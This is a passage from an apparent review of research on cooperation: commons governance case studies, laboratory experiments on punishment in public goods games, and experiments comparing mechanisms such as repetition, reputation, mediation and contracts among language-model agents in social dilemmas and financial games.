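They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for the smallest sets of conditions that go with an outcome. The method requires complete information, which only 27 cases had. Among these, they found four combinations of conditions that led to success. Most included clear resource boundaries, benefits in proportion to contributions, accountable monitors and cheap ways to settle disputes, but each also required five or six other conditions. A community would therefore need nearly everything on the list, which doesn't help a designer who has to choose what to add first.

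To check whether the combinations applied to the other 42 cases, Baggio and colleagues ran the analysis twice more, treating all conditions with missing data first as absent and then as present. The results varied enough that they warned against treating any combination as general. They were more confident that successful communities had rules suited to local conditions and benefits proportional to contributions, whereas failed communities rarely did.

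The importance of other conditions seemed to depend on the resource. Clear limits on who may use it mattered more for mobile resources such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation canals. But the evidence on fisheries is thin, because information was missing on whether monitors were accountable in 13 of the 20 and on graduated sanctions in 12.

### Why the associations don't give a forecast

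A designer wants to know what would happen if a community adopted a rule it doesn't have. Case studies show which communities had the rule and how they fared. That isn't the same as the effect of adopting it, partly because researchers choose which communities to study. Agrawal notes that single case studies tend to concentrate on successes.

Suppose researchers are three times as likely to write about a success as about a failure. The 8 failures among the 39 cases with clear limits on users would then represent 24 actual failures, and the true success rate with clear limits would be 56 per cent instead of 79. The rate without clear limits would fall from 8 to 3 per cent. The association would remain, but a forecast based on the published cases would be too optimistic. If researchers also prefer to write about successes with clear rules, the published cases exaggerate the association too.

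Researchers also have difficulty separating the effects of conditions that occur together. Cox and colleagues describe a study of two forests in Nepal. In Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them through contributions from each household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to overharvest the forest by the end of the study. The municipality in Dhulikhel had also banned all harvesting, although villagers had traditionally collected leaf litter for their animals and fallen twigs for firewood. The overharvesting could be due to the guards' lack of accountability to users, the unsuitable ban, or both. A researcher would need forests with only one of these problems to separate their effects.

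The condition of a resource can also affect which institutions its users adopt. Two statistical studies in India, one of forests and one of 48 irrigation systems, found that communities with more guarding did better. A third, by Agrawal and Chhatre, found that among 95 forests, those with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in poor condition, so the correlation does not show that guards damage forests.

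Researchers can also make the opposite error and credit an institution with cooperation that would have happened anyway. Singleton and Taylor, whose criticism Cox and colleagues discuss, argued that Ostrom's successful cases were all communities whose members depended on one another, and that this interdependence explained why they could both follow the principles and sustain themselves. Cleaver found a similar pattern in western Zimbabwe, where people preferred negotiating a consensus to imposing sanctions. The village that seemed to manage its water best also cooperated well in many other activities and had a lively social life. Copying its water rules in a village without those relationships might achieve little. Laboratory experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the rules themselves, as they have done with punishment and with rules that groups choose, but field researchers usually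 have to study communities under the rules they already have.

### More variables than cases

Controlling for all these differences requires many cases. Agrawal compared three major books on the commons: Ostrom's, one by Wade on 31 villages in South India, and one by Baland and Platteau that reviewed many studies. Together the books listed 36 conditions for success, or 24 after he removed duplicates. He then added others from the wider literature, such as how predictable the resource is and how closely users are connected to markets, which brought the list to 33. Yet even the best-known studies usually had no more than 15 to 30 cases.

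When there are more conditions than cases, many explanations fit the data equally well. If each of 33 conditions is either present or absent, more than 8 billion combinations are possible. Even the 11 conditions that Baggio and colleagues studied can combine in 2,048 ways, and their 27 complete cases could cover at most 27 of them.

Agrawal argues that the effects of many conditions depend on the circumstances. Clear boundaries may help when a resource is predictable and its users stay in one place, while herders who have to follow the rain may do better with flexible ones. In the Sahel, groups of herders share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it. Similarly, a fair division of benefits usually seems to help an institution last, but in a very hierarchical society an unequal division may be more durable. If each condition always had the same effect, researchers would not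 need to observe every combination, and a few hundred comparable cases might be enough to estimate all 33 effects. But 33 conditions form 528 pairs, and in any pair the effect of one condition might depend on the other.

In *Common Property Institutions and Sustainable Governance of Resources* (2001), Agrawal called listing the conditions for success "a flawed and impossibly costly research task". In 2002, he proposed that researchers instead test short causal chains, choosing cases that differ in the relevant causes. For example, small groups and isolation from markets might increase dependence among members, which might then lead to clearer boundaries and more durable institutions. A researcher could test one link at a time with relatively few cases. Agrawal (2023) still described causal analysis of the commons as an emerging emphasis.

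### Diagnosis instead of a universal remedy

In *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas*, Ostrom (2007) argued that scholars should stop looking for simple models that yield universal solutions and instead diagnose each case by its attributes. Her framework starts with the resource system, such as a fishery; the units people take from it, such as fish; the users; and how they govern the resource. These four jointly affect how people interact and what results, within a wider economic, political and ecological setting. Under these headings she listed 51 more specific variables, including how mobile the units are, how many users there are and how they monitor one another.

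She answered Agrawal's concern about the number of variables by arguing that not every variable matters in every study. Complex systems have parts that work fairly independently, so a researcher can often examine one part without measuring everything else. This is a reasonable hope, but it conflicts somewhat with her claim that replacing one variable in a combination can produce a very different result. If she is right about that, a researcher cannot safely leave out a variable without already knowing which others it interacts with.

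Ostrom used Hardin's pasture to show how the framework could lead to a prediction. Hardin's argument requires five assumptions:

- The resource is a pasture.
- Nobody governs it.
- The herders own their animals and can sell them.
- There are enough herders to damage the pasture.
- Each herder decides independently and maximises their own short-term return.

Under these assumptions, the herders will overgraze the pasture. Ostrom found nearly the same conditions, and the same result, among fishing fleets that exhaust one coastal stock and move on to the next. But Maine's lobster fishery recovered from a crash in the 1920s and 1930s. Hardin's prediction was therefore right for a particular kind of case, but he mistakenly extended it to all shared resources.

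The framework organises the variables but does not specify their effects. It includes the number of users, for example, but not whether a larger group helps or hurts, and Agrawal found researchers arguing for each. Ostrom wrote only that further work would "hopefully" enable researchers to answer which outcomes a set of rules was likely to produce in a given setting. McGinnis and Ostrom (2014) described the framework as a work in progress and said that Ostrom had wanted to begin building a common vocabulary. Researchers have used it as a vocabulary. *The Social-Ecological System of Farmers' Current Soil Carbon Management*, for instance, used its categories to structure interviews about Australian grazing land.

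A later version came somewhat closer to a forecast. According to ASU News' *Professor presents updated way to study complex systems*, Ostrom identified 10 variables that affect how likely users are to organise themselves. But predicting whether users will create an institution doesn't establish whether it will leave them better off. A diagnosis can still help a designer avoid obvious mistakes, such as banning firewood collection where people depend on it, but the designer also needs to know what each plausible remedy would do in that setting to choose between them.

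Hardin's assumptions yield a prediction because the last one specifies how the herders decide, but a small change to the situation can make that assumption fail. Ostrom wanted a firmer theoretical foundation than her book had provided, and *Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012)* recounts that she developed one partly through laboratory experiments. When participants decided anonymously and could not communicate, they overharvested, as game theory predicted. When they could talk face to face between rounds, they came close to the best joint harvest, even though nothing bound them to what they had said and game theory predicts that such talk makes no difference. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so predicting the different outcomes would have required a better account of how people respond to conversation.

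## When does punishment leave a group of people better off?

Laboratory experimenters, who can assign the rules, have studied punishment by fellow players more than any other mechanism. Early experiments showed that punishment raises contributions, and later ones showed that its effect on earnings depends on who is playing, for how long and under what conditions.

### Punishment and free-riding

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play the four-player public goods game. All of them played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between sessions. The experimenters shuffled 72 of the students into new groups every round and kept the other 40 in the same groups throughout. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign punishment points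 to one another.

Each punishment point took away 10 per cent of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1, three points cost 4 and ten points cost 30. Suppose A, B and C contribute everything and D keeps all 20 points, so D earns 44. If A alone assigns three punishment points, A pays 4 and D falls to 30.8. If A, B and C assign one each, they pay 3 in total and D also falls to 30.8. Either way, D ends up with less than the 32 D would have earned by contributing.

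With punishment, the strangers contributed 58 per cent of their points on average, two to four times as much as without it. If players cared only about their own points, the option to punish would have made no difference. They would never punish in the last round, because they would lose points by doing so and get nothing back. By the same backward reasoning as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they would never punish in earlier rounds either.

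The effect was even stronger in groups that stayed together. In the working-paper version of the study, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report that 82.5 per cent of those players contributed everything in the last round with punishment. In the last round without it, between 53 and 75 per cent of players contributed nothing. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2001) repeated the experiment in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* and again found a sharp increase in contributions.

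In 2002, Fehr and Gächter published a second experiment that ruled out self-interest more strictly. The 240 participants never met the same person twice, so a punisher could not benefit if the target behaved better later. Even so, 84 per cent of participants punished somebody at least once.

These results measure contributions, so the effect on net welfare has to be estimated separately. Strangers contributed an average of 11.6 points with punishment and between a quarter and a half of that without it. At 0.6 points of payoff for each extra point contributed, the increase was worth roughly 3.5 to 5 points per player per round. Punishment therefore left the players better off only if its total cost per player per round was less than that.

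### When players punish contributors

Most of the early evidence came from Western Europe and the United States. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the same experiment run with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups again played the four-player game, staying together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each point a player spent on punishment removed three from the target, and players did not learn who had punished them.

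In every city, players punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, they also punished people who contributed as much or more, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. The cities differed far more in antisocial punishment than in how they punished free-riders. The table shows average contributions out of 20 in six of the cities. The last column uses the break-even calculation from the earlier sanctions example.

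| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Most the average player can spend per round before the group loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 0.9 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | Nothing |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | Nothing |

In Muscat and Athens, contributions were no higher with punishment than without it, so every point that players spent on punishing was a loss to the group. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions without punishment were a poor predictor of contributions with it. Without punishment, players in Muscat contributed more than players in Boston, but with punishment they contributed little more than half as much.

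Antisocial punishment accounts for much of this difference. When punishment was available, people contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). When Herrmann and colleagues compared groups within the same city, an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 1.3 points lower, while an extra point of punishment for free-riding was associated with contributions only about 0.5 points higher. These are correlations, but it makes sense that low contributors would have little reason to contribute more if they expected to be punished for that too.

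Revenge is one likely reason that players punished contributors. In most of the cities, players who had been punished in one round punished contributors more in the next, and the effect was highly significant in seven of them. Some of this antisocial punishment may have been well meant, because the definition includes players who contributed little and punished others for contributing equally little. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. With one group of students per country, though, it is hard to say which feature of a society is responsible.

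Players in this experiment could not see who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to take revenge on. Nikiforakis adapted Fehr and Gächter's design to let players punish those who had punished them. Contributions then declined steadily towards full free-riding, at about the same rate as in games without punishment. This happened both among strangers and in groups that stayed together. The early success of punishment therefore depended partly on a rule against retaliation that few real groups could enforce.

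### Short games and long games

Most punishment experiments lasted ten rounds or fewer. This might make punishment look worse than it is, because a group has to pay for punishment at the start but may need very little once everybody contributes. In 2008, Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this by having groups of three play for either 10 or 50 rounds. In the short game, punishment raised contributions but not earnings. In the long game, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not.

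Suppose the group in the earlier example is 2 points a head worse off with sanctions in each of its first eight rounds, but then contributions settle at 18 and the average player spends only 0.2 points per round on punishment. The average payoff is now 30 points per round, which is 7.6 more than without sanctions. After 10 rounds the average player is still 0.8 points behind, but after 50 rounds is about 303 points ahead.

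The calculation assumes that the group settles down. In Athens it might never have done so, and a longer game would then only have added to the losses.

### When a fine displaces other motives

People often cooperate for reasons other than avoiding penalties, and a penalty can weaken those reasons. In 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. Six centres introduced a small fine for parents more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine.

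One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and then came to see the fine as a price for extra childcare. This adds a sense of obligation to the deterrence condition for audits. Suppose that a player in the four-player game would gain 12 by keeping all 20 points, but contributes because they feel an obligation worth 13 to them. The organisers then introduce a fine with an expected cost of 5, and the player's sense of obligation drops to 4. The total is now only 9, so the player keeps the points. An expected fine of 8 or more would have restored cooperation. A weak sanction can therefore reduce cooperation even when a stronger one would have maintained it.

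Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild. Both explanations fit the finding that lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. The study also measured lateness, not welfare. Some parents may have been glad to pay to arrive late, but the teachers presumably didn't like having to stay.

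In experiments also published in 2000, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis found a similar problem with rules imposed from outside. Villagers in rural Colombia decided how much time to spend collecting firewood from a forest, knowing that this would cause erosion and spoil the local water. After some initial rounds, some groups faced a weakly enforced government quota, while others could talk to one another instead. People under the quota made more selfish choices than before and earned less on average than those who could talk, although standard theory predicted that even weak enforcement would help.

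Penalties do not always have this effect. In most of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied, low contributors gave more after others punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also cite evidence that even expressions of disapproval, which cost the target nothing, can raise contributions. A penalty can remind people of an obligation or replace it, and which it does depends on more than the penalty's size.

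### Varying 14 features at once

By this point, researchers had shown that the players, the length of the game and the chance to retaliate could each matter. But they usually changed one feature at a time, so they could not tell how much each one mattered compared with the others, or how they combined. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features in a single programme of experiments:

| Aspect of the game | What varied |
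|---|---|
| Size and length | 2 to 20 players; 1 to 30 rounds; whether players knew how many rounds remained |
| Contributing | Any amount or all-or-nothing; whether points started with the player (opt-in) or in the pot (opt-out); a return of 0.06 to 0.7 per point contributed |
| Information | Whether players could chat; whether they saw each other's earnings; whether they saw who had punished or rewarded whom |
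| Punishment and reward | Whether each was available; what it cost to use; how much it took from or gave to the target |

They sampled 360 experimental conditions from the possible combinations, and 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions. Each experiment compared otherwise identical games with and without punishment. In the first wave, they covered many combinations but usually ran each version only once. In the second wave, they chose 20 new combinations at random and ran each version 8 to 12 times, which gave more reliable results for fewer settings.

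Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent in the first wave and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. Average earnings, on a scale from 0 (total free-riding) to 1 (full cooperation), fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second decrease could be due to chance.

The effects behind these averages varied widely between settings. In the first wave, the 43 per cent gain mentioned earlier was from 0.56 to 0.80, and the 44 per cent loss was from 0.78 to 0.44. In the second wave, the largest gain was 29 per cent, from 0.63 to 0.81, and the largest loss was again 44 per cent, from 0.72 to 0.40. In the four-player game, these second-wave changes would be a gain of about 2.2 points per player per round and a loss of about 3.8.

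These extremes probably overstate the true range, because the highest and lowest of 20 imprecise estimates are usually partly due to luck. In the first wave, the researchers could estimate the effects only by pooling similar settings, and the 44 per cent loss came from a cluster of just six settings. The estimated change there was −0.34 with a standard error of 0.22, which is not clearly different from zero. The 43 per cent gain is more certain, with an estimated change of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.07. The researchers estimate that a little over a third of the variation between settings reflects real differences and the rest is sampling error. But the evidence that real differences exist is reasonably good. If punishment had the same effect everywhere, variation as large as they found across the two waves would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

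*Science* published the study in April 2026 as *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026). The abstract of this version gives the same sample size and range of effects.

### Forecasting new games

The researchers trained five kinds of statistical model to predict earnings with punishment, using 150 pairs of games from the first wave. The best was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that gives a weight to each feature and, here, to each pair of features. The pairs allow the effect of game length, for example, to depend on whether players could chat. The method penalises large weights and reduces many to zero, which makes the model less likely to fit noise in the data.

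The table gives each forecast's typical error (the root mean square error) on the 20 new settings, in percentage points of what a fully cooperative group would earn.

| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Punishment changes nothing | 7.1 |
| Punishment has the same average effect everywhere | 6.8 |
| Every group earns the first-wave average with punishment | 6.6 |
| Average forecast of 53 academics | 6.5 |
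| Average forecast of 500 laypeople | 6.4 |
| Elastic net | 4.5 |

In the four-player game, where full cooperation earns each player 32 points, the model's error would be about 1.4 points per round and the academics' about 2.1. The improvement is useful, but an error of 1.4 points is still large compared with the gains and losses at stake. Average error also does not measure how often a forecast correctly predicts whether punishment will help or harm, which is what a designer cares about most.

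None of the 553 individual forecasters did better than the elastic net, though the best layperson came extremely close. Unlike the models, the human forecasters had no first-wave data to learn from. Their median time per forecast was under 30 seconds, and the academics received no payment for accuracy. The comparison shows that experts could not readily combine 14 features in their heads, but not how well they would do with the data and time to study it.

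Another weakness is that the researchers registered the models' forecasts only after running the 20 new settings, although they had registered the settings themselves beforehand. They waited because each forecast required the group's earnings without punishment. They fitted the models only to first-wave data, but acknowledge that registering the whole fitting procedure before collecting the second wave would have been stricter.

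### Which features mattered

Alsobay and colleagues tested which features the elastic net's forecasts depended on by shuffling the values of one feature at a time among the new settings and measuring how much the error increased. Shuffling whether players could chat increased the error by 60 per cent. The second-largest increase, 18 per cent, came from shuffling whether contributions were opt-in or opt-out. Other features had smaller effects, including the number of rounds, at 11.5 per cent.

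Chat consistently made punishment more beneficial, as did the option to reward others. The researchers suggest that players could use chat to agree on what they expected of one another and whom to punish, so fewer punishments would be arbitrary or vengeful. Players could also share the cost of punishing, which would ease the problem of second-order free-riding.

The effects of most other important features depended on the rest of the game:

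- **Number of rounds.** Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat, and less so when they could see each other's earnings.
- **Opt-in or opt-out.** Starting with the points in the pot made punishment more beneficial if players could withdraw any amount, but less beneficial if they had to withdraw everything or nothing. Seeing each other's earnings weakened the benefit and strengthened the harm.

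The first of these findings qualifies what Gächter, Renner and Sefton found. If longer games help only when players can talk, extra rounds alone won't make punishment leave a group better off. The two results may still be compatible. Gächter, Renner and Sefton's groups had three members and played up to 50 rounds, while the later study included groups of up to 20 and stopped at 30 rounds. Small groups may be able to settle on a norm without talking if they play for long enough.

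The price and strength of punishment had almost no effect on forecast accuracy, although many earlier experiments focused on them. The researchers suggest that context may matter more than the design of the punishment, or that their model may have fitted quirks in the first-wave data. Two effects may also cancel out, because a stronger punishment deters more for each point spent but destroys more each time somebody uses it.

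It is harder to explain why the features interact as they do. Players who see that free-riders earn more may lose interest in punishing them, or they may use the information to retaliate. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so the model can predict an effect without identifying its cause.

### How far the forecasts reach

The elastic net can predict the effect of one institution, at least roughly, in new public goods games within the ranges the researchers sampled. Nearly all the players were English speakers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The model would not distinguish a group in Boston from one in Athens, yet punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston and slightly lowered them in Athens. Its forecast for Athens would probably be too optimistic.

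Players may also do something that the training data does not cover. In one first-wave game, 15 players used the chat to organise a ring in which everybody spent all their points on rewarding one another. They earned 27 times as much as a fully cooperative group would have earned through contributions alone. The researchers excluded the game as an outlier, which was sensible for estimating typical effects. But the models were therefore not trained on such a case, and a designer who relied on their forecasts would not have anticipated it.

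Alsobay and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts carry over to other games, to players who aren't human, or to other mechanisms, such as reputation systems or fines from an authority. Almaatouq, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that there was a large gap between these games and real settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advised policymakers who want to know how an intervention would work to run a similar set of experiments in their own setting.

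## Which mechanisms raise cooperation among language-model agents, and in which games?

Most experiments with people test one mechanism at a time. Earlier experiments with software agents did the same, partly because programmers had to build a different agent for each mechanism. A language model can take part in any mechanism that an experimenter describes in words, so the same agents can play under several. Tewolde and colleagues used this to run what they believe is the first study to compare cooperation mechanisms side by side.

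### Four games and six models

The models played four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as in the earlier example.
- In the public goods game, three players each hold 1 point and either keep it or contribute it. Contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally, so each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns their own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 earn 5 each, but one who switches to 4 earns 6. The same temptation exists at 4 and at 3, so rational sellers end up at 2.
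- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. Keeping always pays the partner more, so a rational investor holds back and each gets 4.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. They gave the actions neutral names, such as A0 and A1, so that the models would choose based on the payoffs instead of recalling a famous game.

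Every combination of models played each game three times under each mechanism, except under reputation, where partners had to change. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. Three runs are too few to judge any single pairing, so Tewolde and colleagues base their conclusions on pooled results. They rescale the payoffs in every game so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

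Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of playing another round together and could see the last three rounds. The reputation mechanism used the same settings, but partners changed at random each round. In the simple version, players saw what their new partner had recently done and to whom. In the fuller version, they also saw the earlier games of that partner's former partners, and of those players' partners.

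### Proposing, voting and signing

Mediation and contracts required more of the models, which had to design these mechanisms themselves. Each model proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would take for the players who delegated to it, depending on how many did. The mediator in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example would be a good proposal. For a contract, each model stated how many points a player choosing each action would receive from the other players or give to them.

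The players then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Players could delegate to the winning mediator or act for themselves. The winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

This procedure can work even if some agents propose bad contracts, because a group needs only one good proposal, provided its members recognise it and vote for it. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. Designing contracts was harder in the trust game, where 83 per cent of Claude's contracts would have stabilised cooperation, compared with between 50 and 67 per cent of the other models'.

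### Which mechanism worked where

The last column of the table gives the averages that Tewolde and colleagues report. The other columns show their average payoffs in each game, converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
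| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated regularly. Contracts had the best average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. Contracts and mediation were nearly equal in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition beat both in the trust game. Neither form of reputation helped in the traveller's dilemma. Designers of a platform where agents invest with one another might therefore do better to keep the same partners together than to build a system for collecting payments.

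The software enforced contracts and operated mediators without deducting points, so the scores don't reflect the resources needed to run a mechanism. They also don't show how unevenly contracts could divide the gains. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had cooperated. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

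### What happens when users switch to better-scoring models

These averages assume equal numbers of each model. In a real market, users may switch from a model that earns them little to one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this switching with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which types that score better against the current population gain a larger share of it.

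At each step, the simulation multiplies a model's share of the population by e raised to the power of 0.1 times its payoff, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Suppose two models start with half the population each, and one earns 0.9 while the other earns 0.4. After one step the higher earner has 51.2 per cent. If the gap in payoffs stayed the same, it would have 99.3 per cent after 100 steps. But the gap changes, because a model that exploits others earns less as their share shrinks.

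After 1,000 steps, the average score without a mechanism had fallen from 0.072 to 0.021, as the dynamics eliminated the occasional cooperator. The average rose to 0.992 under repetition, 1.000 under mediation and 0.999 under contracts. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best model to second-worst. The simulation does not cover reputation, because partners changed every round and the payoffs could not be assigned to particular match-ups.

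The simulation changed only how common each model was. No model learned, so GPT-4o still scored badly against the final population. The result shows that, under these three mechanisms, the models that cooperated with one another also earned the most. It also suggests that much of the gap between repetition, mediation and contracts comes from how well each mechanism works when weaker or less cooperative models are present, since the gap almost vanished once those models were gone.

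### Why the same guarantee gave such different results

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but Tewolde and colleagues were surprised by how much their results differed in practice. One possible explanation is strategic legibility, Tewolde's term in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* for how easily an agent can understand what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. With a contract, the agent is told the new payoffs directly, and with a mediator, it only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, it has to interpret a history, work out what that history predicts, and decide how to respond.

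Three findings support this. The fuller reputation system did worse than the simple one, although the theorem requires the extra information. When the models explained their decisions under reputation, 58 per cent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions, far more than under any other mechanism. And in the prisoner's dilemma with simple reputation, cutting the chance of another round from 90 to 70 per cent raised the score from 0.32 to 0.54, even though players then had less reason to protect their records.

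But legibility does not easily explain the results of the stag hunt, a fifth game that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. In this game, cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates, and mutual cooperation pays each player 5 points. Players averaged 3.67 points without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, the least effective mechanism, and 4.96 with simple reputation, the most effective. If the models had simply been unable to understand a partner's history, reputation should not have worked so well here.

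The results may depend on how much each mechanism requires an agent to trust other agents. A well-designed contract or mediator requires very little trust, because it protects a cooperative agent from exploitation. Repetition works only if an agent expects its partner to reciprocate, and reputation works only if an agent expects strangers to reward a good record.

The models had little reason to expect such a reward. Under reputation, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most models free-rode or undercut the other seller at least half the time, so the records were poor from the start. The stag hunt avoids this problem because a player who expects the partner to cooperate gains nothing by defecting. But this explanation, like the one based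 on legibility, is post hoc, and no experiment has yet measured trust or legibility independently of the cooperation they are supposed to explain.

Tewolde also cautions that the study compared particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. This matters because mediation and contracts included a proposal stage and a vote, which let agents settle on a plan before playing. Under reputation, agents saw one another's histories but had no way to agree on what counted as a good record. A vote might make reputation more effective, much as conversation made punishment more beneficial in the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues. An experiment that lets agents propose and vote on a norm for reading reputations is needed to tell whether reputation itself is weak or whether agents need a chance to agree on how to use it.

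### Why another study found that reputation works

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about reputation in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). They had language-model agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing scenario with voluntary participation, and an investment game similar to the trust game. Without a reputation system, the agents exploited one another until cooperation broke down. With RepuNet, their reputation system, cooperation lasted in all three.

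After each encounter in RepuNet, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also updates a description of how others probably see it. It can then gossip about the partner to a third agent, who may revise its own opinion. Finally, each agent decides whether to stay connected to its partner or cut the tie. The design differs from that of Tewolde and colleagues in nearly every respect:

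| | Tewolde and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a partner | An accurate list of recent actions and payoffs | An opinion and a score, from experience and gossip |
| Choice of partner | None; partners change at random | Agents can keep or drop partners |
| Response to a known defector | Defect in return, or accept the loss | Also possible to leave |
| Attention to one's own reputation | Agents see their own history | Prompts ask agents to assess how others see them |

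The freedom to leave is probably the most important of these. Suppose a cooperative agent meets a known defector in the prisoner's dilemma. If partners are assigned at random, the agent can either cooperate and get nothing, or defect and add a defection to its own record. In the simple reputation system, its next partner may not be able to tell that the defection was justified. In RepuNet, the agent can instead end the relationship, which doesn't look like cheating. Ren and colleagues found that cooperative agents formed tight clusters and isolated those who exploited others.

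RepuNet thus combines several mechanisms, and information about past behaviour is only one of them. When Ren and colleagues removed any single component, cooperation fell, and sometimes it collapsed completely. These results suggest that information about past behaviour may not be enough on its own, which is close to what Tewolde and colleagues found.

RepuNet may change the agents as well as the game. Each agent has a written personality and is regularly prompted to consider its own reputation, which is meant to help it behave well. This could raise cooperation even if no other agent acted on the reputations. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding partner choice to the simple reputation system and keeping everything else the same, including the instruction to maximise one's own points.

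### Bank runs, loans and crowdfunding

In the games so far, a mechanism leaves the underlying problem unchanged from one round to the next. In finance, each decision alters the situation that everyone else faces. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested the same three commitment mechanisms in three financial structures to see why a mechanism might work in one and not in another:

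- In a bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to keep their money in a bank. Those who stay to the end receive 1.114 per unit if the bank survives, and those who withdraw get back 1.
- In debt rollover, eight creditors have lent to one borrower. Their loans come due two at a time, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each creditor can demand repayment or renew the loan. The borrower's assets start to mature only in round 4.
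- In crowdfunding, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. A pledge pays 1.15 if the project launches, but earns no interest while it waits.

These games resemble the stag hunt. Agents do best by cooperating if enough others do, so none of the games is a social dilemma in the strict sense. The danger is that agents protect themselves because they expect others to do the same.

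Under paid commitments, the bank, borrower or project founder offers agents money for a binding promise to stay. Under unpaid agreements, the same central party asks for a promise without paying, and agents can leave after giving notice. In a coalition, the depositors, creditors or backers organise themselves, see how much other members have committed and can vote to announce the total to outsiders. The table shows average welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0) to the best (1).

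| | No mechanism | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.215 | 0.507 | 0.615 | 0.737 |
| Debt rollover | 0.168 | 0.514 | 0.627 | 0.555 |
| Crowdfunding | 0.792 | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.921 |

Without a mechanism, the bank failed in 77 per cent of trials and the borrower defaulted in 83 per cent. The bank-run prompt may have contributed to the bank failures by reminding depositors that heavy withdrawals could be a sign of risk. All three mechanisms helped on average in every structure. Coalitions did best in bank runs and crowdfunding, unpaid agreements did best in debt rollover, and paid commitments did not do best in any of them.

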